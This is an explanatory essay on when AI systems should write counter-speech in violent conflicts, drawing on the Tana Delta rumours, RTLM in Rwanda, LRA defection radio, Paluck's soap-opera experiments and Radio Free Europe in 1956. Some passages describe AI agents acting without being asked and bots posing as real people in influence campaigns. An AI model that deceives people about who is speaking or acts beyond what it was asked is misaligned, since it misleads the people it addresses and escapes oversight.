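# When AI systems should generate persuasive counter-speech in violent conflicts

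## What is counter-speech, and who would use AI to produce it in a war?

Counter-speech is speech that answers hateful or inciting speech in order to weaken its effect on those who spread it, those it targets or onlookers. People who use it leave the original message in place and reply to it, correct it or defend those it attacks. Activists, charities and ordinary users have written such replies themselves for years. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them in seconds, and some of the people who might want them live in or near a war.

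Suppose two communities in a farming district have fought before. One evening a false text message spreads, saying that the herders across the river have received guns and will attack that night. A schoolteacher who has received it from three cousins pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a reply to the village group that will stop the young men from crossing the river to attack first.

The schoolteacher is invented, but there have been many real rumours like this one. Between August 2012 and January 2013, massacres between Orma herders and Pokomo farmers in Kenya's Tana Delta killed an estimated 170 people. *Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015) traced much of the fear behind the killing to rumours, many of them false. Christopher Tuckwood directs a project there for the Sentinel Project, a Canadian charity. He told the American broadcaster VOA that one community might hear that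 the other was collecting weapons for an attack, and that such rumours are mostly false but can set off real attacks.

The charity responded with a phone service called Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?". Residents send in a rumour, staff and volunteers check it with police, local leaders and other contacts, and the service sends back what they found. It is unknown whether the service prevented any killings, because the evidence is mainly from surveys, and Boyd and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from them. But the service shows what the schoolteacher's task involves when people do all of it.

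### Dangerous speech and its neighbours

The river rumour insults nobody, so "hate speech" describes it poorly. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) defines hate speech as attacks on people because of the social group they belong to, or seem to belong to. Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, coined "dangerous speech" for expression that can make its audience more willing to condone or commit violence against another group. Dangerous speech can work through fear as well as hatred, and it overlaps only partly with hate speech.

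| Term | What puts a message in the category | An example from the district |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | It attacks people for belonging to a group | "Herders are filth." |
| Dangerous speech | It raises the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group | "The herders have guns and are coming tonight." |
| Incitement | It creates an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against a group | "Cross the river now and burn them out." |
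| Counter-speech | It answers hateful or inciting speech to weaken its effect | "I rang two people at the camp. Everyone is asleep. Who saw these guns?" |
| Counter-narrative | It offers a prepared alternative to an armed group's account, without replying to any one post | A short film in which a former fighter explains why he went home |
| Propaganda | It presents one side's selective case to win support, with true or false material | An army radio station that reports only the herders' raids |
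| Influence operation | It belongs to an organised campaign to shape a population's opinions or behaviour, often from a hidden source | Forty accounts of "local mothers" that an intelligence office runs |

The rows classify messages by different properties, so one text can fit several rows. Hate speech is defined by its content and dangerous speech by its likely effect. Incitement is also a legal term, and the UN guidance that the Carter Center quotes sets a high bar for treating it as a crime, with intent among the criteria. An influence operation is defined by the organisation behind the words. *Threat and Remedy* (Rieger and Haim, 2026) describes the Doppelgänger campaign, which from 2022 put up dozens of websites that copied the look of trusted Western news outlets and mixed disinformation with stolen news stories. The campaign would still have been an influence operation if every article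 on those sites had been true. Likewise, if the forty "local mothers" post a calm and accurate correction of the river rumour, they are both producing counter-speech and taking part in an influence operation.

Researchers differ on how broadly to define counter-speech. The Dangerous Speech Project defines it as direct responses to speech already in circulation. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, also counts material that offers alternatives to extremist content, which includes most counter-narratives. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about AI in a war, because a direct reply must address a particular claim about the world and can be wrong about it.

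### How dangerous is the rumour?

Benesch judges a piece of speech by its message, audience, context, speaker and medium. The river rumour is worrying on nearly all five counts.

The river rumour predicts an attack, which is one of the most common patterns that the Dangerous Speech Project has recorded. Scholars call the deliberate version "accusation in a mirror", a term from a propaganda manual found in Rwanda after the 1994 genocide, which advised accusing the enemy of the violence one's own side intended. A prediction like this makes killing look like self-defence. Whoever started the rumour may have intended that effect, but the cousins who forwarded it almost certainly did not. *Defusing Hate* (Brown, 2016) points out that a false rumour of a coming attack can be dangerous even if no one intends violence.

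The audience is already frightened, but not everyone in it will react alike. George Washington University's *Countering hate speech* (2021) stresses that the effect of a hateful message depends heavily on what its hearers were already disposed to believe. The Dangerous Speech Project advises judging by the most susceptible people in the audience, here the young men rather than the schoolteacher. Past bloodshed and competition over land or water also make a message more inflammatory. The Tana Delta had both, plus a long election campaign.

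The speaker is the unusual factor here, because nobody knows who wrote the message, but each recipient got it from a relative. People who pass on and distort other people's material can matter more than its author. In 2017, a clip that seemed to show a child being kidnapped spread on WhatsApp in India. Somebody had taken it from a Pakistani charity's awareness film and cut the part where the child comes back safely. Mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018 as rumours of this sort circulated.

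The last factor is the medium. A message persuades better where people have no other source to check it against, and the Tana Delta had no local radio station. Language also matters. Several Kenyans told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Swahili with their heads, and one in their mother tongue with their hearts.

Of the five factors, only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary, and the river rumour has both. Placing a message on a spectrum is still an educated guess, and it requires someone who knows the language and the place. The same five factors help in planning a reply. The schoolteacher can't change the district's history but can choose the speaker (an elder the young men respect) and the medium (a voice note in their own language).

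### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Given the schoolteacher's request, it will produce fluent text that resembles a good reply. It has no information about what is happening across the river tonight unless someone provides that information or connects the model to a source.

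The most obvious change AI brings is that counter-speech takes less time and effort to write. In autumn 2022, students in a University of Notre Dame course pasted a hateful comment into a chatbot and asked for a list of responses. Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025), in *Tending to the Digital Commons*, recall that remarkably good options came back in seconds. (Schirch taught the course, but the result would not be surprising now.) Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which counter-speakers named the effort of writing a convincing message as a common barrier. They also cite a German study in which only 25% of those who saw hate speech online had stepped in.

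AI can also produce a lot of text in many languages. Una Hakika carried out 369 investigations in its first 24 months, roughly one every two days. A model could write 369 replies in about an hour and put each of them into Swahili, Orma and Pokomo. The Pokomo versions may be poor, though. The 2009 census counted about 95,000 Pokomo, and Obermaier and colleagues note that machine-learning systems are worse at detecting hate speech in smaller languages. Models probably write less well in those languages too.

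A model can also tailor counter-speech to each person, using whatever they have revealed about themselves. A worried grandmother and a nineteen-year-old with a machete need different messages. For most uses, I suspect the ability to hold a conversation is a bigger change than tailoring.

A chatbot, unlike a text message, can respond when a reader objects that his cousin saw the trucks. It can keep talking with him for an hour if needed, and with thousands of other people at the same time. Obermaier and colleagues observe that human counter-speakers could never have the time for sustained, personal exchanges on that scale.

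Using AI to write replies doesn't speed up the checking. A member of the Sentinel Project has described receiving a volunteer's message in the Kenyan town of Mpeketoni that said the village of Pandanguo was under attack. The team had no contacts there. They got one name from a local partner, but then the phone network failed, and it took them up to two hours to establish that the report was false. A language model would have saved them only the minute or so it took to type the answer. The charity's later figures show the same imbalance. According to Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*, the project's rumour system reached more than two million people between 2020 and 2022, while subscribers submitted about 2,900 distinct rumours.

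Sending a correction too widely can also do harm. When a rumour is incendiary, Una Hakika sends its findings only to the places that reported it, because people who have not heard the rumour might take in the alarming half of the message and skip the denial. When a rumour turns out to be true, the staff may briefly delay their answer while they consult local leaders, and they add context that the rumour has lost, for instance that the "battle" was a fight between a few individuals. A schoolteacher with a chatbot and a list of every phone number in the district has none of these safeguards.

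### Who sends it, and in what form

The deployer is the organisation that runs an AI system and decides what to use it for. The meaning of a message such as "No attack is planned tonight. Stay at home" depends on who sends it.

- From an army, it comes from a party to the fighting, and readers will wonder what the army gains if they stay indoors.
- A government may look partisan even when it is trying to keep order. In March 2015, reports of bombs near the Pokomo village of Ngao led to a new police camp there. The rival Orma village of Kipao then sent in a report that the government was collaborating with Ngao.
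- A UN mission often has orders to protect civilians and a radio station to reach them with, but it is foreign and depends on the host government's cooperation.
- A charity can build trust through local staff, slowly and on a small scale. Una Hakika's pilot had 1,591 direct subscribers, and when users rated the service, its neutrality got the lowest score (7.43 out of 10, so still high).
- A platform can reach all its users at once, and it has tools other than speech. After the killings in India, WhatsApp stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats.
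- A private user such as the schoolteacher has the trust of people who know her, and no editor. The company that runs the chatbot decides what it will write for her but has no say in where she sends it.
- A model may also act without anyone asking. Someone requests a translation of the rumour, and the model adds a warning that it can find no report of an attack. Or an AI agent in charge of a social media account starts answering posts by itself.

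Any of these deployers can use a model in several ways. The most cautious is to have the model write a draft and a person edit it. CREST describes a tool that found anti-Muslim posts on Twitter in English, French and Italian and drafted replies for charity staff. The staff often had to change the drafts, but this took less time than writing replies from scratch. Automated public replies are posted without a human editor. In an experiment on the discussion site Reddit, a bot posing as a real man answered users whose comments were verbally aggressive. In private dialogue, the model talks with one person at length, and usually nobody else sees what it tells them. Broadcast sends one message to many people, by radio or phone. Around Kenya's 2013 election, Brown recounts, the group Sisi ni Amani Kenya had 65,000 subscribers for text messages meant to counter rumours and incitement. People ran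 that project, but a model could write the texts.

Rieger and Haim make a similar division, between AI that helps human counter-speakers, AI that replies by itself and AI that hosts a dialogue between opponents. They warn that treating these as one makes AI look more promising than it is and hides the problems specific to each. In a war, the combination of who deploys the AI and which form it takes matters most. When a charity worker edits a draft before texting it to one village, readers are protected because the worker can catch an error and answer for it. Readers have neither protection when an army holds ten thousand private conversations under invented names, even if it uses the same model and most of the sentences are true.

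### Three audiences

*Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) defines counter-speech by three possible aims: stopping the hateful content, reducing its impact and supporting its target. These aims correspond fairly well to three audiences: the hostile speaker, the onlookers and the threatened group.

Counter-speech aimed at the speaker succeeds if he stops, and perhaps takes back what he said. This is hard to achieve. Public Safety Canada's *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech* summarises research in which correcting falsehoods failed to influence the people who wrote hateful posts, who may hold to their beliefs more firmly when a correction threatens their view of the world. The schoolteacher's cousins are probably easier to persuade, because they are frightened, have no doctrine to defend, and want to know whether the claim is true.

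Many practitioners care most about onlookers. Buerger and Wright (2021) count counter-speech as effective if it keeps people who witness an exchange from spreading vitriol themselves, or if it prompts more of them to speak up. In the district, the measure is cruder. Counter-speech works there if the young men stay on their own side of the river, even if they think no better of the herders. Researchers at George Washington University note that moral, legal and other restraints can keep hatred from turning into violence, so a reply that strengthens one of those restraints is effective even when the hatred remains.

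The threatened group is the herders, whom the rumour accuses. Counter-speech might help them by showing that some of their neighbours reject the accusation, or by giving them enough warning to move their families. A private conversation between a chatbot and a young man in the village gives them no such support, because they never see it. A message that helps with one audience can also endanger another. "The herders have no guns" may be the most calming sentence the schoolteacher could send to her neighbours, but anyone who still means to cross the river would also learn from it that nobody on the other side can shoot back.

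## Can broadcasting start or stop killing?

Much of the best evidence on whether messages can change how many people die in a war comes from radio in central Africa. A station in Rwanda urged listeners to kill their neighbours. Other stations asked rebels to come home, or told love stories between people from hostile villages. Researchers studying these broadcasts could often count prosecutions, deaths or surrenders, which most studies of online counter-speech can't do. But some of what made the broadcasts work or fail has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot.

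### How hills make an experiment

A radio station's effect on violence is hard to measure because the people who run the station choose who can hear it. Someone who wants attacks on a minority will probably put the transmitter near people who already dislike that minority. If more killing then happens in those areas, the broadcasts may have caused it, or the existing hatred may explain both the killing and the choice of site.

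Hills can help researchers separate the effect of broadcasts on killing from other causes. A ridge between the mast and a village can block an FM signal that the next village receives clearly, and politics did not determine where the ridge is. For example, three hypothetical villages in one district could all be 30 kilometres from the mast, at the same altitude and with the same population, but differ in reception because of the terrain.

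| Village | Can it hear the station? | Can its neighbours? | People who joined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| B | No, a hill is in the way | Yes | 50 |
| C | No, a hill is in the way | No | 40 |

A and B differ only in the hill, and A had ten more attackers. That difference understates the radio's effect if some of the men who heard it in A walked over to B and recruited others there, because B's count then includes part of the effect. C is a better comparison, and measured against it, the radio added twenty attackers in A and ten in B, where nobody could hear it.

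Three villages are too few to prove anything, because village A may just have had a vicious mayor. Across a thousand villages such accidents should even out, since the location of hills is unrelated to who is mayor. High or remote places may still differ in other ways that matter, so researchers also adjust for altitude and distance from the mast. Even then, the method only measures what happens when people *can* hear a station, not whether they switch it on. The main dispute about Rwanda depends on that distinction.

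### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, or RTLM, went on air in July 1993 with pop music, gossip and phone-in shows, and quickly became the most popular station in Rwanda. Hard-liners from the Hutu majority had set it up, and an international tribunal later convicted its founders. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane in April 1994, the station called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. By the end of July at least 500,000 Tutsi were dead.

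Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used the way hills block radio signals to estimate how much of this the station caused. RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. He used radio-engineering software to predict whether an ordinary receiver would pick up the signal in each 90-metre square of the country, then calculated what share of each village had reception, for 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

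For the violence he counted prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the local courts that tried genocide suspects. They had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. His main equation, slightly simplified, is

$$\log(\text{prosecutions}) = \beta \times \text{reception} + \text{controls} + \text{commune effect} + \text{error}$$

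Including an effect for each commune, the administrative unit above the village, compares each village with its neighbours rather than with villages at the other end of the country. The controls include distance from the mast and altitude. The coefficient of interest, β, is about 0.5. Since the left-hand side is a logarithm, going from no reception to full reception multiplies prosecutions by e^0.5, or about 1.65. His estimates of the increase ranged from 62% to 69%.

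Few villages had close to full reception, however, and in the median village only a tenth of the area could pick up the station. A one-standard-deviation increase in reception, which is a more realistic difference, raised prosecutions by 12–13%.

Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same test on Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, and found no effect. This suggests that the RTLM result didn't come from radio access in general, for example through news of the later trials. Because prosecutions might be a bad measure of killing, he also used a 1999–2000 household survey that asked women how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM reception was better, especially among sons, which fits with the killers having mainly targeted males.

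Militia violence in a village rose with the share of people within ten kilometres who could hear RTLM, even if the village itself, like the invented B, could not. Reception further away made no difference. Individual violence didn't spread in this way. In total, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the people prosecuted, or 10%, to the station. About 22,000 of them were in the militia category, 29% of all militia prosecutions, and 16,000 of those came from the spread to neighbouring villages.

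The figure of 51,000 refers to perpetrators, not deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott also estimates about 50,000 deaths, but only by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

### Did people need reception to listen?

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) argues that whether a place had radio reception is a poor measure of whether people there listened. Danning wrote it while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group. People in this part of Africa carry radios around with them, and studies in Zambia and Kenya describe men listening in the fields, at bus stops and in bars. Rwandan farmers mostly work on slopes, where the signal is better than in the valleys. Danning repeats the story of a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio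 to his ear, then climbed down and told everyone what he had heard, including neighbours who may have been counted as having no reception.

He adds that 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, while Yanagizawa-Drott's data show that under 20% of the population could receive RTLM. This is weak evidence, because people also bought radios to hear Radio Rwanda. The portable radios are a more serious problem. But random errors in recording who was listening normally shrink an estimated effect, because they count some listeners in villages without reception and some non-listeners in villages with it. If those are the only errors, RTLM did more damage than estimated.

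The estimate would be too high only if the mistakes were related to the killing. Danning suggests one way they might have been. A government programme had encouraged families to settle either on hillsides or in valley bottoms, and the terrain may have influenced both where they settled and what the software predicted. This is possible, but he does not show that it happened.

Danning also reasoned that if RTLM mattered, knowing a village's reception should help predict how many people took part. To test this, he repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to a different three quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest by participation. Given two random villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it.

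This result is less damaging than it looks. Prosecutions varied enormously between villages for many reasons, and a typical difference in reception shifted them by about an eighth. A medicine that adds a year to people's lives would hardly help anyone guess which of two strangers will live longer, but it would still be well worth taking. The test does show that reception explains very little about why one village was worse than another, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RTLM was *the* cause of the genocide.

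Danning cites another null result, from the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. But most of the variation in reception between communes depends on where the founders put the masts, an influence that the comparison within communes was meant to remove. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm found that killing started sooner in communes with better coverage.

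### What the killers said

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 men who had confessed to taking part in the Rwandan genocide and been sentenced. According to Danning's summary, most said that local people had mobilised them. Straus also points out that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after the bulk of the killing. He concludes that radio alone can't explain how most of the violence began or why most perpetrators joined, though he finds it had some effect on the hard core.

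One commune, Maraba, fits his account well. Nothing happened there for nearly two weeks after the president's death. Then Rwanda's new president came to visit, the killing began the next day, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead. (Maraba also had bad reception, so it says little about what RTLM did where people could hear it.)

The interviews and the statistics conflict less than they seem to. If you ask a man why he joined a massacre, he'll name the people who came to his door. He may not know that one of them had spent the morning listening to RTLM. Straus himself describes a core of local elites and "young toughs" who went from place to place collecting other men, which is how militia violence spreading over ten kilometres would look to the people there. Yanagizawa-Drott quotes a killer who told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that the toughest pressure he and the others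 faced was the enthusiasm of the men from outside.

The point about timing is harder to answer. Prosecution counts don't have dates, so the terrain study can't show whether a broadcast started an attack or kept it going.

RTLM probably drew more people into the killing, largely through a minority of men who then recruited others. The figure of 51,000 is a central estimate with a wide margin of error, and it assumes that the organisers would not have found another way to reach people if the station had gone off the air. Even if the figure is right, nine tenths of the participation would have happened without the radio. The state, the militias and the fear of a real invading army would still have been there.

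Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the effect depended on who lived in the area. The effect of full reception was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. He suspects this is because people who could read were able to check the radio against newspapers. The effect on individual violence was also smaller where Tutsi made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them looked riskier.

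### Calling fighters home

The Lord's Resistance Army, or LRA, is a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s. It became notorious for kidnapping children and making them fight. In 2000 Uganda offered an amnesty to any member who surrendered, but members had good reason to doubt it, because many had been forced to kill relatives or neighbours. So two radio stations in the towns of Gulu and Lira started putting parents on air to tell their sons and daughters that they could come back.

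Defection messaging is the UN's term for broadcasts that urge members of an armed group to leave and tell them how. It grew after 2008, when a military offensive scattered the LRA across the borderlands of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The UN mission in Congo and the American charity Invisible Children built or enlarged small stations there. One of them, Radio Zereda, had been running off a car battery and using the skeleton of an umbrella as equipment, but by 2011 its signal reached almost 200 kilometres.

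Some messages gave practical information about the amnesty and where to surrender. Others were emotional appeals from mothers, or from former fighters who described their new lives. In one transcript, a man who had left the LRA tells one of its officers to bring his soldiers to the Ugandan army or the UN, and promises, "There is nothing bad they do to people here."

Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, estimated the effects of these broadcasts. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and calculated how many minutes of defection messages each square could receive each year from 2008 to 2015. As in Rwanda, some of the variation in reception came from terrain. New stations also kept opening, so they could compare the same square before and after the messages arrived, which controls for anything about the place that stayed constant. They also used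 squares where the signals of several stations happened to overlap, giving fighters there more chances to hear a message.

According to *Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, the broadcasts led to roughly 1,151 fewer deaths and account for 297 of the 2,073 people who came out of the LRA in those years. An extra 20 minutes of broadcasts a day cut attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%. These results from eight years of work are larger than they may look because the LRA was small. It never had more than about 3,000 stable members, and by 2018 it had 200 fighters or fewer.

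In a working paper of July 2018, Armand and colleagues put the reduction at between 2,222 and 2,586 deaths and attributed 520 returnees to the radio. The published figures are around half as large. It's normal for estimates to change between drafts, but the change gives some idea of how much these depend on choices in the analysis. I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

Most of the data come from a database that Invisible Children helps to run, and Invisible Children also supported the radio stations. But the results held when Armand and colleagues used other conflict databases, and when they controlled for military activity and mobile phone coverage. They also placed imaginary radio stations at random on the map, and these had no effect.

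They also surveyed former LRA members in northern Congo. Of these, 95.5% had either heard the messages or heard other members discuss them, and 67% said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to leave. The first figure makes it plausible that radio reached people deep in the bush. The second is weaker evidence of the broadcasts' influence, because the survey could only include people who got out alive, not those who heard the messages and stayed or who died trying to escape.

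The messaging had two side effects. The working paper found that the LRA looted more where messaging was heavier, apparently because it was losing people and needed to steal to survive. Civilians also heard the messages aimed at the LRA, and research in South Sudan found that the messages left them more afraid of an attack.

### What a fighter goes back to

The broadcasts worked better when cotton prices rose and worse when groundnut prices rose. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cotton price measure added a percentage point to the reduction in deaths, on top of about three points from the messages themselves.

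The American Economic Association reports that the researchers couldn't determine the reason. One plausible theory is that labour-intensive crops give fighters a reason to come home, while crops that are easy to seize make it more rewarding to stay and steal. Whatever the reason, a broadcast that says life is better at home is more persuasive when life at home is improving.

It also matters who receives fighters when they leave. Ross writes in *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict* that from 2011 some organisations started calling people who left the LRA "defectors" instead of "returnees", and the UN's leaflets became "defection fliers". Ross sees this change as part of a wider militarisation of humanitarian work.

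A returnee is someone who has gone home, while a defector has left one side of a war for the other. "Defector" is a very poor description of someone the LRA kidnapped at the age of eleven. Using it also signals to Kony's commanders that anyone who responds to the radio broadcasts is helping the enemy, and they already treated the slightest sign of disloyalty as a reason to kill.

Military involvement also affects whether people believe the offer. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events, reported that defection messages had swayed recent escapees, but that they preferred to surrender to American troops because they feared the Ugandan authorities. Whether the radio station's offer was true depended on the soldiers who received the defectors. The article also found that messages worked best when they targeted particular commanders with recordings or photographs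 from their families or from comrades who had recently left.

The promise "you will be safe" differs from an opinion or a plea for tolerance because it is a factual claim about what other people will do, and a listener risks his life by trusting it. Whoever broadcasts it needs an arrangement with the people who will receive the listener, and a way to find out quickly if that arrangement breaks down.

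### A soap opera in Rwanda

Broadcasters have also tried to make former enemies more willing to live together, a broader aim than getting a fighter to leave the bush. Ten years after the Rwandan genocide, the charity LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two villages that fall out over land and government favours until one attacks the other. The villages stand for Hutu and Tutsi, whom the scriptwriters couldn't name because of censorship. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

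The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested *Musekeweya* in a field experiment. She matched twelve communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear the programme. The other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about AIDS and reproductive health. Each community had 40 adult participants, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, Rwandan research assistants brought a stereo, played four episodes and sat with the group over local drinks.

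The second soap opera makes the experiment convincing. Both groups got a story, company, free drinks and visits from researchers, so none of those can explain a difference between them. Listening in groups also suited the setting, since most Rwandans without a radio listened with family or neighbours. The weak point was that *Musekeweya* was also on national radio. Paluck asked the health groups to avoid it for the year and promised them a stereo and the full set of cassettes at the end. If some listened anyway, her results understate the effect.

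The soap opera tried to influence people in two ways. Wise characters explained where violence comes from and how trauma heals, and sympathetic characters showed what decent people do. The explanations seem to have achieved almost nothing. Paluck asked about seven of the programme's lessons, such as that mass violence grows out of small acts and that bystanders share responsibility. None of these beliefs moved in the intended direction. *Musekeweya* listeners were slightly less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions they were also more likely to blame violence on "evil people", the opposite of what the scriptwriters wanted to teach.

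*Musekeweya* did change listeners' sense of how people ought to behave. They were more likely to reject telling their children to marry within their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice after the health soap would have had about a 40% chance after *Musekeweya*. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences, and less likely to call it naive to trust others. But they did not think there was less mistrust in their own community.

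Their behaviour shifted as well. In private, members of both groups agreed that their community had a problem with mistrust. When the researchers asked again in front of neighbours, 39% of the comments in the health groups flatly denied it, against 7% in the *Musekeweya* groups. At the farewell party, Paluck gave each community a stereo and the cassettes, and two researchers quietly watched people argue about who would keep them and who would buy batteries. She reports that the *Musekeweya* groups voiced more dissent and cooperated more.

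These results call for some caution, partly because twelve communities is a small sample. On some questions, such as whether violence builds up gradually, both groups already agreed so strongly that there was little room for change. The line between a belief and a norm is also blurry. "It is naive to trust" was listed as a norm but could easily have been listed as a belief. Still, the health soap showed a similar pattern. Its listeners were more likely to say that every pregnant woman should be tested for AIDS, but their factual beliefs about AIDS were no different from those of the other group, though most people in both groups already had the facts right.

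If Paluck is right, a message can change what people do without first changing what they think of the other side. Someone who still distrusts the herders across the river may stay home because he now believes that people like him don't join raids.

### When talking made things worse

In Rwanda, emotion and conversation seemed to be part of how the soap opera worked, so adding more conversation was a natural next step. Paluck tried this in eastern Congo, where fighting was still going on. For a year, a random half of the broadcast regions in the study heard a soap opera followed by a talk show on ethnic tolerance, which encouraged listeners to discuss the issues and consider the other side's point of view. The other half heard only the soap opera.

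The talk show got people talking, but it also clearly backfired, meaning it had the opposite effect to the one intended. *Is it better not to talk?* (2010) reports that the show's listeners were less tolerant than people who heard only the soap opera. They also dwelt more on grievances and were less likely to help members of their community whom they disliked.

A likely explanation is group polarisation. When like-minded people discuss something, their views tend to become more extreme, because they mostly hear each other's arguments and grievances. It may also have mattered that Congo was still at war, and that Rwanda's government prevented open discussion of ethnicity, so Rwandan listeners had fewer chances to rehearse their grievances together. We can't tell from the experiment whether these explanations are right. We also can't tell whether the soap opera by itself was good or bad for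 Congolese listeners, because everybody in the study could hear it.

In a later study in the same region, *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?* (2015), researchers asked 1,522 people in North and South Kivu about their attitudes after reminding some of them of a peace drama. The reminder made people more inclined to see other groups as fellow victims, but the effects overall were again mixed. Being reminded of a programme is also rather different from following it for a year.

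How people discuss a radio programme afterwards may matter as much as the programme itself. Larson and Lewis (2024) ran an experiment on attitudes to refugees in four Ugandan villages, though it did not use radio. They suggest that whether an effect lasts may depend on how people talk about the message afterwards. Few studies of persuasion follow those conversations.

### From a shared radio to a private screen

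FM broadcasts brought 297 people out of the LRA. Whether a fluent AI that speaks to each fighter individually would bring out many more depends on why the broadcasts worked.

Broadcasts can influence killing partly by giving people practical information. RTLM told listeners that nobody would punish them for killing or looting, and sometimes told them where to find particular victims. Broadcasts aimed at LRA fighters told them where to surrender. A language model can pass on such information if someone supplies it, but it can't ensure that an amnesty is honored. If it invents a safe meeting point or repeats an outdated one, its fluency makes the mistake more dangerous.

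A fighter who hears his mother's voice in a broadcast learns that she is alive and wants him back. AI-generated text can contain the same message, but it isn't evidence that the message is true. A model could still help his family write or translate what they want to say, which is a much more modest role than persuading him itself.

The shared experience of listening together is probably the hardest part of broadcasting to reproduce in a private chat. When forty people listen to a soap opera together, each hears the story and sees the others hear it. If the hero refuses to join the mob and nobody in the room objects, everyone learns something about their neighbours. A chatbot can tell a young man that most people in his village want peace, but he has no way to check, and the claim may well be a guess.

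Coordination raises a similar problem. In Rwanda, militia violence hardly rose in villages with patchy RTLM reception but climbed steeply once most of a village could hear the station, although Yanagizawa-Drott warns that these estimates are imprecise. People find it easier to join an attack, or to stay home, when they expect others to do the same. An elder's voice note in the village group might make people expect their neighbors to stay home, because everyone knows that everyone else has received it. A hundred private messages, each tailored to its reader, might not, even if each is better written.

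The audience will be different as well. Most of the area where the LRA operated had neither a mobile phone signal nor other FM stations, so the messages had few rivals. Someone who can open a chatbot can also open WhatsApp, where his cousins are. And RTLM's influence was strongest where fewest people could read, which are also the places where written text of any kind is least use. (Spoken AI might get round this.)

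The effect of a broadcast also depends on its audience's prior attitudes. Danning cites research on Nazi radio which found that antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and had the opposite effect in places without one. A model could in principle do better than a broadcast because it can find out a person's views before it responds, and adapt to them. But the Congolese talk show also invited people to air their views, and it left them angrier. We can't tell from radio research whether talking with a patient model would work better than talking with neighbours who share the same grievances.

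AI would at least make exposure easier to measure. A chatbot's operator knows who opened which message and for how long, so researchers would not have to estimate exposure from how hills block a broadcast signal. They could still miss effects on people who hear the message secondhand. If a young man reads a reply on his phone and talks his brother out of joining an attack, a study that compares users with non-users will count the brother as unexposed.

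## When has persuasion from outside put its own audience in danger?

An LRA fighter who left the bush in response to a radio appeal could die for it, a risk the broadcaster did not share. In Hungary in 1956 and Iraq in 1991, foreign stations urged people to revolt against their governments or encouraged those already doing so. Many listeners concluded that foreign troops would help them, but none came in time.

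### Hungary, 1956

Radio Free Europe (RFE) was a CIA-funded American station in Munich. Hungarian émigrés wrote and read its Hungarian programmes, which ran nearly round the clock. On 23 October 1956 students marched in Budapest. The security police fired live ammunition, and the Soviet army intervened. Most of the fighting had stopped by 30 October, and the prime minister, Imre Nagy, promised free elections and neutrality. On 4 November the Soviet army attacked again and crushed the revolution.

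Johnson (2006), in *Setting the Record Straight*, used scripts, tapes and internal orders to work out what RFE had broadcast. He discloses that he spent nearly half his career at RFE and its successor. The written orders were cautious. From 1951 they included warnings not to promise Western intervention, and according to a policy memo of March 1956, there was no likelihood that the West would use force to free Eastern Europe.

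Some of the broadcasts were much less cautious. On 30 October, speakers gave tactical advice, including how to make a Molotov cocktail, and claimed that the Hungarian fighters were stronger than the Soviet army. On 1 November, a commentator urged listeners to keep their weapons, though he added that he wasn't telling them to use the weapons pointlessly. Commentators also heaped abuse on Nagy, partly because they wrongly believed he had helped call in the Soviet troops.

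On 4 November, during the second attack, the editor Zoltán Thury reviewed an article from the London *Observer* predicting that pressure on Washington to send military help would become inevitable. Thury added that in Western capitals "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy is expected at any hour". The station aired more than 500 programmes in that critical month, and no reviewer has found another that suggested military help.

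Yet when RFE commissioned a survey of 1,000 Hungarian refugees in Austria, half thought American broadcasts had given the impression that the United States was willing to fight for Hungary. Refugees are not a random sample of listeners, and some may have confused American stations with others such as Radio Madrid, which claimed that Western volunteers were massing on the border. Still, one press review can't explain an impression that widespread.

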